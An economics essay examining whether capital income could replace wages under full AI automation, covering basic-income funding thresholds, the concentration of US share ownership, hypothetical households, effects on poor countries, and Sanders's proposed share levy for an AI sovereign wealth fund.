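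To keep pace with an economy growing at rate g, a household has to let its wealth W grow at g too, so it can spend only (r − g)W a year, where r is the return on its wealth. With a return of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, a household with $1.25 million can spend $25,000 in the first year. Its spending then rises by 2 per cent a year and reaches $50,000 after 35 years. To spend $50,000 now and still keep pace, it would need $2.5 million.

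| Growth rate (return of 4%) | First-year spending from $1.25 million | Capital needed for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | $37,500 | $1.67 million |
| 2% | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| 3% | $12,500 | $5 million |

By this rule, the $726,000 per adult from today's wealth would pay only $14,500 in the first year if the economy grew by 2 per cent. For a single household, g is the growth of income per person, but for a fund that supports a whole population it is the growth of total income, because newcomers and children who come of age also need a share.

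The rule stops working if growth reaches the return on capital. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If that lasted and the return stayed at 4 per cent, a household that wanted to keep pace with the economy could spend nothing. Fast growth from automation would probably raise the return as well, but nobody can say by how much. People could also reasonably choose not to keep pace and accept a smaller share of a far richer economy, as long as the payment still covered what they needed.

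The country as a whole can spend only what remains of output after investment and public services. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) uses investment of 22 per cent of GDP, yearly wear of 5.6 per cent of the capital stock and growth of 1.1 per cent. In the long run, investment has to cover wear and growth, so the capital stock settles at 0.22/(0.056 + 0.011), or about 3.3 years of output. Replacing worn-out capital then takes about 18 per cent of GDP, and adding capital takes about 4 per cent. The table adds an assumed 15 per cent for public services such as schools, courts and defence, and keeps output at its mid-2026 level.

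| Use of output | Share of GDP | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out capital | 18% | $22,100 |
| Additional capital | 4% | $4,400 |
| Public services (assumed) | 15% | $18,100 |
| Left for households to spend | 63% | $75,800 |
| Total | 100% | $120,400 |

A $50,000 income for every adult would cost $13.5 trillion, or about 42 per cent of GDP. That fits within the 63 per cent, so a fully automated economy no richer than today's could afford it. Growth should be deducted only once, however, because households that reinvest part of their return under the r − g rule are paying for some of the additional capital in the table.

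Taxes on wages now pay for many public services. Under full automation, capital income would have to pay for those services as well as the $50,000 payment, so the public would have to collect about 69 per cent of all income left after replacing worn-out capital. If output doubled while the payment stayed at $50,000 and public services kept their share of GDP, the figure would drop to 44 per cent. The public could collect the same total by owning capital or by taxing its owners. Since owners would receive the payment too, the net transfer from richer to poorer people would be somewhat smaller than the total collected.

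### Paying a basic income from AI profits

Nayebi's model starts from much less ambitious figures. It calculates how capable AI would have to be for its profits to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which Nayebi estimates would cost $3.1 trillion, or 11 per cent of GDP. The model fixes the share of tasks that machines can do at 42 per cent and assumes that no new kinds of work appear. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.66, so output depends heavily on the tasks that machines cannot do.

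AI capability, written here as C, is the productivity of automated tasks compared with automation before AI. A value of 1 means no improvement. The budget balances when

basic income / GDP = public share × (1 − cost share) × capital share

The public share is the part of AI profits that the government receives through taxes or ownership. Nayebi sets it at 14.5 per cent, the midpoint of official estimates of the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits. The cost share is the part spent on running, training and supervising AI, about 50 to 60 per cent. With these values, AI must be 5 to 6 times as productive as earlier automation. Raising the public share to about 33 per cent lowers this threshold to about 3, and beyond 50 per cent each further increase helps less. If costs take 75 per cent of the profits, the threshold rises to about 8 at today's public share.

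The threshold of 5 to 6 fails a simple check, though. For a payment of 11 per cent of GDP with a public share of 14.5 per cent and costs of 50 per cent, the budget formula gives

capital share = 0.11/(0.145 × 0.5) = 1.52

Capital income would have to be 152 per cent of GDP, or 190 per cent with costs of 60 per cent, and neither is possible. The error arises because Nayebi holds the ratio of capital to output constant while capability rises. With the model's figures, the capital share is then about 0.14 × C^1.52, which reaches 100 per cent when C is about 3.6 and keeps rising. The same formula gives a capital share of 14 per cent before any improvement from AI, well below the 20 to 40 per cent that developed countries have had.

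At a public share of 33 per cent, the required capital share is 67 to 83 per cent. That is possible but would already be a drastic change from today. The forecast that AI could cross the threshold between 2028 and 2052, depending on how fast it improves, has the same problem and should not be used for planning.

The cost share is also too high for a whole economy. Nayebi takes the upper figure from an estimate of OpenAI's profit margin, but much of what an AI company spends is income for chip makers and electricity suppliers, and the government can tax that income too. If only about 20 per cent of capital income went on replacing worn-out capital, a public share of 14.5 per cent would pay for the $12,000 once capital received 95 per cent of GDP, and a public share of 33 per cent would be enough at a capital share of 42 per cent. These figures still support the model's qualitative conclusion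 that the public's share of profits matters at least as much as how productive the machines are.

The policy looks cheaper than it is for two other reasons. The government already spends what it raises from corporate taxes, so the basic income would need new revenue or spending cuts. And the threshold is lower when a few firms dominate AI, because they earn larger profits for the state to collect, but those profits come from higher prices, which recipients of the basic income also pay.

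### Would firms run out of customers?

A common objection is that full automation would defeat itself, because people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that a machine could do for $30. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of the lost pay from other sources. Replacing the worker then lowers the worker's income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35.

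With seven firms in the industry, the firm that replaces the worker loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30. It therefore weighs a $70 saving against a $5 loss. In one of the paper's examples, where each further task is harder to automate, every firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, and workers lose pay. The firms' owners would earn more if every firm stopped at 35 per cent, but no firm gains by stopping alone.

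The reasoning explains why firms may automate too much even when they foresee the damage, but it doesn't show that an automated economy must run out of buyers. The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and it leaves out where the $30 for the machine goes. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume instead that owners spend part of their profits on those products, the damage shrinks. In the example, sales stop falling if owners spend half of each $70 saving this way, which replaces the lost $35.

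Across a whole economy, the $100 a worker loses becomes income for others, with $70 going to the firm's owners and $30 to the companies that build and power the machine. If they all spend or invest it, total demand is as large as before, because investment also buys things that firms sell, such as data centres. Demand can still fall short if owners hold on to their money and nobody borrows it, as happens in recessions. Governments can respond by spending more and central banks by lowering interest rates, though not always fast enough.

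The customers would change. Supermarkets in a town without jobs would lose sales, while builders of power stations and makers of luxury goods would gain them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry also cut spending in others. That is true, but a model of one industry also leaves out the owners' spending. Their theory predicts mass layoffs together with falling profits, and they acknowledge that layoffs on that scale had not happened when they wrote.

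Owners as a group could therefore do without wage earners as customers as well as workers. Anyone designing payments to households cannot count on firms to support them in order to protect their own sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also tested whether giving workers part of the profits would stop firms from automating too much, and found that it helps only slightly. Even if workers in the seven-firm example received all the profits, each firm would still automate about 61 per cent of its tasks, down from 65, because workers would spend half of that money outside the industry. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, since a firm would get back only about 7 cents in sales for each dollar it paid workers. A basic income would not change how much firms automate, because a firm gains the same amount from replacing a worker with or without it. A tax of $30 on each automated task would correct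 the excess automation by charging the firm for the sales its rivals lose.

These results concern the pace of automation and are little evidence against shared ownership as a source of income. Profits paid to workers still support them, even if the payments barely slow layoffs. If people spent all their income on goods the model covers, as they nearly would in a model of the entire economy, full profit sharing would remove the distortion. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this spending pattern as an extreme case, but it is the more relevant one for a reform that covers the whole population.

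### When land and energy become dearer

A payment of $50,000 is enough only if it covers food, housing and heat, and automation would not make everything cheaper at the same rate. Land stays limited even when machines can build more machines. Barnett describes how, in the long run, a large enough population of AI workers could make food expensive by bidding up the price of farmland, which can also hold computer hardware. Energy supply can grow, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and in the meantime data centres compete with homes for electricity.

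A hypothetical household spends $20,000 of its $50,000 income on rent, food and energy and $30,000 on everything else. Automation then cuts the price of everything else by 90 per cent. If the price of necessities doubles, the household's old purchases cost $43,000 and it is better off. If the price triples, necessities alone cost $60,000, which the household cannot afford. The old purchases become unaffordable once necessities cost about 2.35 times as much as before.

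Average prices could hide this. Suppose a second household spends $500,000 a year, including $50,000 on necessities. If necessities triple in price and everything else falls by 90 per cent, the same purchases cost it $195,000. The two households' combined purchases then cost 53 per cent less, so an index that counts every dollar equally would show prices falling by that much even while the poorer household went hungry. A payment linked to general inflation would therefore be cut when people needed more.

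So far there is little sign of such a squeeze in the division of income. According to Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, natural resources' small share of income has been fairly flat and might take a long time to rise much. But that share is an average over everyone, so rents in a particular city can rise long before the share rises.

The national calculation still holds if land becomes very expensive, because landowners' rents are capital income. But a fund that held only shares in AI companies could grow and still fail to cover its members' rent. Owning land or energy would protect members better, because the fund's income would rise with their costs. Homeowners already have this protection, at least for housing, and the homes that Americans live in were worth $49.8 trillion in June 2026. Tenants pay more rent when land becomes more expensive, but homeowners do not. Anyone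 designing such a fund should therefore compare its payment with the actual cost of a modest home, food and energy, and repeat the comparison with those costs doubled and tripled.

### The years before the gains arrive

Even if capital income could replace wages once full automation is complete, it might fall short during the transition. Wages can fall as soon as firms start to replace workers, while the extra output may come only after firms have built the machines and reorganised production around them.

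Building the machines uses output that people could otherwise consume. Nayebi notes that some East Asian countries have invested around 40 per cent of GDP. If the United States raised its investment from 22 to 40 per cent to automate quickly, the amount left for households would fall from 63 to 45 per cent of GDP, or about $54,200 per adult. Paying every adult $50,000 would then take almost all of it. Borrowing abroad to pay for imports could let households consume more, but the country would owe part of its later gains to the lenders.

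Output would have to grow by 40 per cent before 45 per cent of it was worth as much as 63 per cent of the original output. At the annual growth rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, that would take eight years. At the second quarter's rate of 2.2 per cent, it would take more than fifteen. Automation might make growth much faster than either rate, but people who had already lost their jobs would need income before output had grown enough.

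Capital income could also fail to replace lost wages even if output doesn't shrink, because profits may rise years before the public has a claim on them. Suppose workers lose a fifth of the $15.9 trillion that employers pay them each year, and a new public fund takes five years to pay anything substantial. Replacing the lost pay in full would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about $16 trillion over the five years before interest. If the federal government borrowed it all, its debt would rise from $34.9 trillion to about $51 trillion.

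Such borrowing makes sense if the later gains are real and the government can collect part of them. If automation stalls after displacing a fifth of pay, the government still owes the debt without receiving those gains. Growiec and colleagues cite research that supports taxing consumption during this period, because a constant tax rate does not discourage people from accumulating capital. Whatever the source of money, a proposal needs to show, year by year, how much pay households lose, how much they receive from the reform and who covers the difference.

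## Finding who would have no income under present ownership

A fully automated economy could produce enough for everyone and still leave many households with nothing, because its profits would go to whoever already owned the machines. A designer can trace the money by taking each household's present income and striking out its wages, along with any payment that other people's wages finance. What remains is

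income = return × capital owned − interest on debts + promises that others can still keep

The promises are mostly pensions. Transfers that the government could fund by taxing capital instead of wages are left out, because that switch would itself be a reform.

### How unequally Americans own capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount. Trammell puts the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every dollar of capital earned the same return, each household's income would be proportional to its wealth, so the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in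 2014.

The 0.75 is uncertain, because Trammell originally cited 0.83 from a bank's report that is no longer online. Other figures provide a rough check. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. CBS News reports, from Federal Reserve data, that the richest 1 per cent of households held 31.7 per cent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90 per cent together. That was the highest share since the series began in 1989. These figures imply a coefficient of at least 0.69.

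Shares in companies matter more than total wealth here, because companies would own most of the machines. The richest 1 per cent held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The next 9 per cent held $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026). Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, reports that these two groups own 88 per cent of all shares outside retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve puts the poorer half's portion at 1.1 per cent (*Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). The last column of the table combines these figures, and the 2023 column comes from Trammell.

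| Households by wealth | Part of all shares, 2023 | Part of all shares, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 39% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 6% | about 11% |
| Poorer half | 1% | 1.1% |

The difference between the columns may reflect revised estimates as much as any real spread of ownership. Trammell calculates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 from the 2023 column by assuming that everyone within a group owns the same amount. Holdings within each group are unequal, so the true figure must be higher. The same method gives a minimum of 0.87 for late 2025.

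The Federal Reserve also surveys families every three years, and *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) summarises the latest results on shares. In 2025, 44 per cent of families owned no shares, even through funds or retirement accounts, up from 42 per cent in 2022. Only 19 per cent owned shares in individual companies directly. Their median holding was $30,000 and their mean holding was $524,300, which implies that fewer than 10 per cent of families own at least 97 per cent of directly held shares.

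Owning some shares also doesn't mean being able to live on them. At a 4 per cent return, $30,000 yields $1,200 a year. Retirement accounts are larger and more common. Revell (2026) reports in *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans* that 54.9 per cent of families have one, with a median value of $106,000. At the same return, that would yield $4,240 a year, about a twelfth of the $50,000 target used earlier.

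Income statistics can improve while this problem gets worse. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports that income inequality fell slightly between the last two surveys, as median family income rose 7 per cent after inflation and mean income fell 6 per cent. Over the same three years, the median net worth of the richest tenth rose 31 per cent to $3.6 million (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*), while that of families without a high school diploma fell 55 per cent (FitzGerald, 2026, *The Most Shocking Line in the Fed's New Wealth Report*). Tracking income alone would have missed these losses among the households most dependent on wages, which owned little to begin with.

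### Four households without wages

The following households are invented. The renter earns $45,000, has $2,000 in the bank and owes $30,000 at 8 per cent interest. The homeowner earns $70,000 and has a $400,000 house with a $150,000 mortgage at 6 per cent, but no shares. The retired couple own their home outright and receive $36,000 from Social Security, $30,000 from a former employer's pension fund and $4,000 from $100,000 of shares. The founder earns $200,000 and owns a $50 million stake in a private AI company and $500,000 of other shares.

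The table shows each household's yearly income after it pays interest on its debts. The founder's income includes his or her share of the company's profits, even if the company keeps the money. The last column shows what each household's income would be if company profits doubled.

| Household | Now | Wages end | Wages end and profits double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | $42,680 | −$2,320 | −$2,320 |
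| Homeowner | $61,000 | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Retired couple | $70,000 | $28,000 | $38,000 |
| Founder | $2.22 million | $2.02 million | $4.04 million |

The renter has no income but still has to pay rent. Higher profits don't help, because the renter has no claim on them.

The homeowner is worth $250,000 on paper, far more than the renter, but is nearly as short of cash. The house provides shelter that might cost $20,000 a year to rent, but it provides no more shelter as machines become more productive, and it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Trammell points out that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. The building wears out. Trammell expects nearness to other people to lose value too, but that is more doubtful, since people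 may want neighbours even if they have no jobs to travel to. Even so, a homeowner who hopes to sell or take in a lodger must find somebody with an income. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so many families who look like owners of capital are in this position.

The couple's $70,000 comes from Social Security, a pension and their own shares. Social Security relies mainly on payroll taxes, so the table sets it at zero to show how much is at stake. Congress could fund it from other taxes, and pensioners' votes give it a reason to, but it would have to decide to do so. The pension fund in the example has enough assets to pay 80 per cent of the promised $30,000, or $24,000. The rest depends on future contributions from the employer, who may have no staff to contribute for, or from taxpayers if the employer is a government. If profits double, the fund can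 pay the full $30,000, but any surplus belongs to somebody else, so only the income from the couple's own shares can keep growing with production.

Pensions are still the most widely spread form of capital income. The richest 0.1 per cent of households hold about a quarter of all shares outside pensions but only 1.6 per cent of entitlements to fixed pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). However, about 30 per cent of families aged 45 to 64, the group closest to retirement, have no retirement plan of any kind, according to Beren's *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%* (2026).

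The founder barely notices losing a salary. But almost all the founder's wealth is in one company, and if a rival's product replaces the company's, the founder is left with $20,000 a year from other shares. Tracing income from today's ownership shows who holds the claims now, but not which companies will survive.

### Why the gaps could widen

If everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. Inequality would then settle at a very high level. Trammell suggests a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Any lasting difference in people's saving rates or returns would push inequality higher.

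A household that lives entirely on capital and saves a fraction s of a return r sees its capital grow at the rate s × r. Suppose two households start with $1 million each and earn 10 per cent, but the first saves 80 per cent of its income and the second saves 20 per cent. After 30 years the first has about $10 million and the second $1.8 million. While production needs workers, rising wages pass some of the first household's gains on to others, but full automation removes this effect. Richer people have generally saved more of their income than poorer people, and Trammell notes that this holds all the way up the income scale, so the cost of necessities cannot be the main reason. Nobody knows whether the pattern would survive full automation, but wealth gaps would keep growing if some people persistently saved more than others, whatever their reasons.

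Returns also differ between investors. Trammell cites Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010. Much of this gap arises because good investment advice has a fixed cost. If research costs $50,000 a year and adds one percentage point to the return, only an investor with more than $5 million gains by buying it.

Financial frictions are the costs and barriers that keep savers from earning the full return on capital. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), Bond and Kremens have modelled what happens when these frictions differ between people as automation nears completion. Even a small difference in returns adds up. If two households start with equal capital and reinvest everything, but one earns 8 per cent a year and the other loses three points of that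 to fees and low interest on small deposits, the second will own only 24 per cent of their combined capital after 40 years. Its share will keep shrinking towards zero. Workers today can make up for a poor return by saving more of their wages, but a household with no wages can't.

Automation may also raise the return itself. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, model households that build up fortunes and occasionally lose everything, after which they have only their wages and start again. In the long run,

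return = d + p × q × capital share

Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, d is the return at which people would keep their wealth constant if p were zero, and q measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time. The capital share is net of depreciation. If p is 3 per cent and q is 2, raising the capital share from 20 to 40 per cent increases the return by 1.2 percentage points. Fortunes that survive then grow faster. Part of the gain from automation also goes to owners as a higher return instead of funding more investment, so wages are more likely to stagnate than in models with a fixed return.

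Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their model to match the fall in the US labour share since 1980. In the model, real wages then fell at the bottom and middle of the income scale. Its index of inequality among top incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which means that the top 1 per cent's share of the top tenth's income rose from 35 to 45 per cent. The increase in the index was about three quarters of the rise that other economists had estimated from data. This shows that automation could have caused much of the rise but doesn't prove that it did, and Moll and colleagues present the exercise as an exploration of what such models imply.

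In the model, inequality stays within bounds because rich families sometimes lose their fortunes and other families build new ones from wages. If full automation reduced wages to zero, families would still sometimes lose their capital, but they would have nothing to rebuild with.

### Companies that do not need small savers

Small savers can buy shares only in companies that sell them to the public. Trammell reports that the proportion of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess. Publishing the details would help small investors judge the company, but would also help competitors. A large investor can examine the technology in confidence, and so will pay more for the shares. Small savers can still invest in some private companies indirectly,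 because public companies own parts of them, as Microsoft does of OpenAI in Trammell's example. AI could also make it easier for small savers to invest in private companies, by making unusual companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply.

Companies put up with the cost and publicity of a stock market listing because it gives them access to the public's savings. They have less reason to do so when the public has little to invest. Edhan and Hellman describe a point they call breakaway, at which automation can pay for its own expansion:

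saving by owners of capital and AI ≥ investment needed to continue automation

Suppose an economy produces 100 and has to invest 22, and owners save 45 per cent of their income. When owners receive 40 of the 100, they save 18, and workers' savings have to supply the other 4. When owners receive 50, they save 22.5, and the economy no longer needs workers' savings. This could happen long before full automation, while labour still received half of all income. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who look ahead may begin to rely less on workers' savings while that money is still useful to them, because they expect it to run out. Their model treats saving rates as fixed, so it doesn't predict when this would happen. It suggests that workers may lose their importance both in production and as a source of finance, and that companies may want small investors' money only for a limited time.

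### Inheritance in place of saving from wages

Most people who own capital without having inherited it saved it from their pay. They buy assets in working life and sell them in old age, often to younger workers who are doing the same. Without wages, a person's starting capital would be

fraction the parents pass on × parents' wealth / number of children

If parents with $1 million leave 60 per cent of it to three children in equal shares, each child gets $200,000, which yields $8,000 a year at 4 per cent. The children might be 60 before they receive it. Trammell expects that either parents will give their children much more while they are alive or inequality between generations will grow enormously, especially if people live longer.

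That gap has already begun to grow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026) reports that median net worth fell 23 per cent among the youngest families and rose 37 per cent among the oldest between 2022 and 2025. Many young people already depend on relatives. The Federal Reserve found that 49 per cent of adults under 30 lived with a parent in 2025, up 12 percentage points since 2019. High rents and falling job prospects can both keep young adults at home, so the increase is weak evidence about automation, but it gives some idea of how young people would depend on their parents if they could not earn enough to live independently.

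Heirs have often spent family fortunes, which has kept wealth from concentrating without limit. In an automated economy, the heirs of someone who spent everything could not earn it back. Trammell therefore expects rich families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. Such trusts would protect those descendants but also keep ownership concentrated.

### Would it be enough to buy shares now?

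If capital is going to receive most of the income, it makes sense for an individual household with money to spare to buy some while its wages still allow it. Shares worth $100,000 yield $4,000 a year now and would yield $8,000 if profits doubled, so they insure the household against the change that threatens its wages.

Replacing a wage this way is much harder. At a 4 per cent return, building up $1.25 million takes savings of about $13,000 a year for 40 years, $42,000 a year for 20 years or $104,000 a year for 10. The 20-year plan would take more than two thirds of what employers now pay per adult. A person with only ten years is unlikely to save that much on an ordinary salary.

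Many households can't start buying shares. According to *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026), only 63 per cent of adults could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. The renter in the example would do better to repay a debt at 8 per cent than to buy shares that earn 4. Most workers also don't think they are in danger themselves. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, cite a December 2025 survey in which 60 per cent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry, but only about 10 per cent feared losing their own job to AI.

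People can also use up their savings before profits rise. Someone with $200,000 in shares who loses their job and spends $40,000 a year will have nothing left in under six years. If profits rise only after that, the gains go to whoever bought the shares. Share prices may also fall. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

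Choosing the right shares is also difficult. Trammell points out that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods, not to the railways' owners, and AI companies could likewise end up with a small part of the gains from AI. Trammell advises readers who want a significant place in the future distribution to start early, get into private AI companies and take unusual risks, but warns that "you will probably go bust". That advice is for overtaking other owners, and a household that wants a secure income should do nearly the opposite and hold a broad fund, which will not make it rich but is likely to own some of the winners.

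The advice works least well for the population as a whole. When a worker buys an existing share, somebody else sells it, and the country has no more machines than before. If everyone tried to buy at once, prices would rise and each buyer would get less income per dollar. New saving can pay for new machines, but the shortfall calculated earlier was more than four years of national output. People born after wages had disappeared could not follow the advice. Their income would depend on what their parents had bought and kept, or on a claim that the law gave them.

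### Countries that own little capital

The same tracing works for countries. For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, mainly because they had many workers and few machines. A company that moved sewing machines and production methods to a country with low wages could earn a high return, and wages rose as more companies came.

Suppose income per person is 15 times as high in one country as in another. If the poorer country grows at 6 per cent a year and the richer at 2, the poorer one catches up after 70 years. Under full automation, low wages are no longer a reason to build a factory anywhere, and income depends on capital. If both countries earn the same return and save the same fraction of it, the ratio stays at 15. Trammell takes this argument from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), who concluded that catch-up growth would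 end once capital could easily replace labour.

Factories might still go to poor countries, but much less of their income would stay there. Suppose a foreign-owned factory produces 100 and pays 60 in wages and 5 in rent to local landowners. With a 20 per cent tax on the remaining 35, the host country keeps 72. If machines replace the workers and the owners keep the savings, the country keeps only the rent of 5 and a tax of 19, or 24 in all. Its GDP would not show this loss, because output inside the country has not changed.

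Natural resources help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oilfield in the world, they would get only about 5 per cent of world income from them, unless that share rose. They own much less than that. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell.

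Poor countries would not necessarily become poorer. Farmers who own their land could go on feeding themselves, and cheap machine-made medicine or teaching could improve their lives even if the gap with rich countries never closed. Countries that pay for imported food and fuel by exporting clothes or running call centres are in more danger, because automation would undercut those exports. The money that migrants send home is also at risk, because it comes from wages. A reform that divided American capital among Americans would not help a garment worker abroad whose employer had bought machines. That worker's government could share out only the capital that it or its citizens owned, plus whatever it could raise in taxes.

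## Choosing how the public would acquire capital

A public body could hold capital for households that own none, or give it to them, but it would first have to acquire that capital. A government can require companies to hand over shares all at once, require them to issue a few new shares every year, buy shares with tax revenue, or accept shares that companies give away. The choice affects who bears the cost, how quickly ownership changes, and how much new capital people build. The amount of new capital matters to workers as long as wages depend on it.

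### A levy paid in shares

A share levy is a tax that companies pay in their own shares instead of cash. If a company has N shares and the public is to own a fraction f of it, the company issues

new shares = N × f/(1 − f)

A company with 100 shares would issue about 5.3 new shares to create a 5 per cent stake, or 100 to create a 50 per cent stake. It would keep all its cash, machines and staff. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each old share would entitle its holder to a smaller part of the same profits.

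U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. Under the bill, any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares for a federal fund to own half of it. The bill defines AI businesses to include data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so it would apply to chip makers and robot builders as well as AI labs.

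The fund would receive every class of a company's shares in the same proportion. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, so a fund with only ordinary shares could be entitled to half the profits and still be outvoted on every decision. With half the votes, however, the state would both part-own and regulate the same companies.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office bases the $7 trillion figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* on current share prices. That is about $26,000 for each American adult. Paying every adult $50,000 a year at a 4 per cent return would take $337 trillion, so the fund would have to become 48 times as valuable to do this by itself.

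If all adults owned the fund equally, an adult with less than about $52,000 in the covered companies would gain from the levy, because half of that holding is worth less than the new $26,000 claim on the fund. Most of the domestic cost would fall on the richest tenth of households, who own 88 per cent of shares outside retirement accounts. Pension savers and employees with company shares would also lose part of their holdings unless the law compensated them.

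A fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in the company's value, and the households that rely on the fund share that loss. This would be true even though the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares. Sanders's office argues instead that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not.

The bill also requires companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, so that the levy applies only to the AI part. This would be difficult for a company that uses AI in every product. Its managers would have a reason to leave valuable patents, data and customers in the part exempt from the levy. After the separation, no company with another kind of business could own part of an AI company, so small savers could no longer invest in private AI companies through listed ones.

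A levy on all large companies would not need a legal definition of an AI business. Half of the shares that American households hold outside pensions would be worth about $28 trillion, four times as much as Sanders's fund. A fund this broad would also benefit if most of the gains from AI went to the companies that use it. But shareholders in companies that gained nothing from AI would pay too. Sanders justifies his levy by arguing that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, and that argument is much weaker for a cement maker.

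The bill has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). In *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

But public stakes have support beyond the bill's natural allies. President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call, but did not specify a size or method. A poll in July 2026 found 69 per cent support for a transfer of 50 per cent. Support may change once people hear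 how the transfer would affect their own pensions.

### Whether investors expect another levy

A levy on capital that already exists need not reduce investment, because the owners of data centres that have already been built cannot avoid it by choosing not to build. New projects can also stay worthwhile. If a company later spends $10 million of its profits on machines that turn out to be worth $15 million, private owners bear half the cost and receive half the gain.

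This argument fails if investors expect the government to do the same again. Suppose they see a chance p each year of another levy that takes a fraction t of their capital, and they want an expected return of 4 per cent. A project must then earn a return r such that

(1 + r)(1 − p × t) = 1.04

| When investors expect another 50% levy | Return that a project must earn |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.0% |
| About once in 50 years | 5.1% |
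| About once in 20 years | 6.7% |
| About once in 10 years | 9.5% |

A government that has taken half of the capital in a levy without visible harm will be tempted to take more, so a promise not to repeat the levy is hard to believe. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Investors who fear a second levy require a higher return, and projects that would earn less do not go ahead, even if the second levy never comes.

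The economic historian Barry Eichengreen studied the capital levies that governments debated or attempted in the twentieth century. Most failed, because owners had time during the debate to move their wealth or organise against the levy. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, where the government taxed large fortunes at rates of up to 90 per cent during the American occupation. Japan's economy then grew very fast for decades. Heavy investment can therefore follow a levy, but investors in Japan could reasonably believe that the circumstances would not recur. A legislature that imposes a levy because AI has made some people rich would find it harder to persuade investors that it would not happen again.

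Two provisions of Sanders's bill make the problem worse, although the bill's supporters describe the levy as a one-time tax. One requires a company that issues more shares after the levy to give the fund an equal number free. This stops the company from shrinking the public's stake, but it also works as a tax on raising money.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has paid the levy, so the fund and the private owners each hold $50 billion. The company then sells new shares to investors for $10 billion. It is now worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors will pay only if they receive shares worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They avoid a loss only if the company uses the $10 billion to pay for something worth at least $20 billion.

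A company can avoid this cost by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits. But Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, and those companies depend most on selling shares. The rule also covers shares that companies give their staff, including those promised before the levy. Giving the fund a right to buy half of each new issue at the price other investors pay would remove the distortion, because the fund could protect its stake without taking money from the project.

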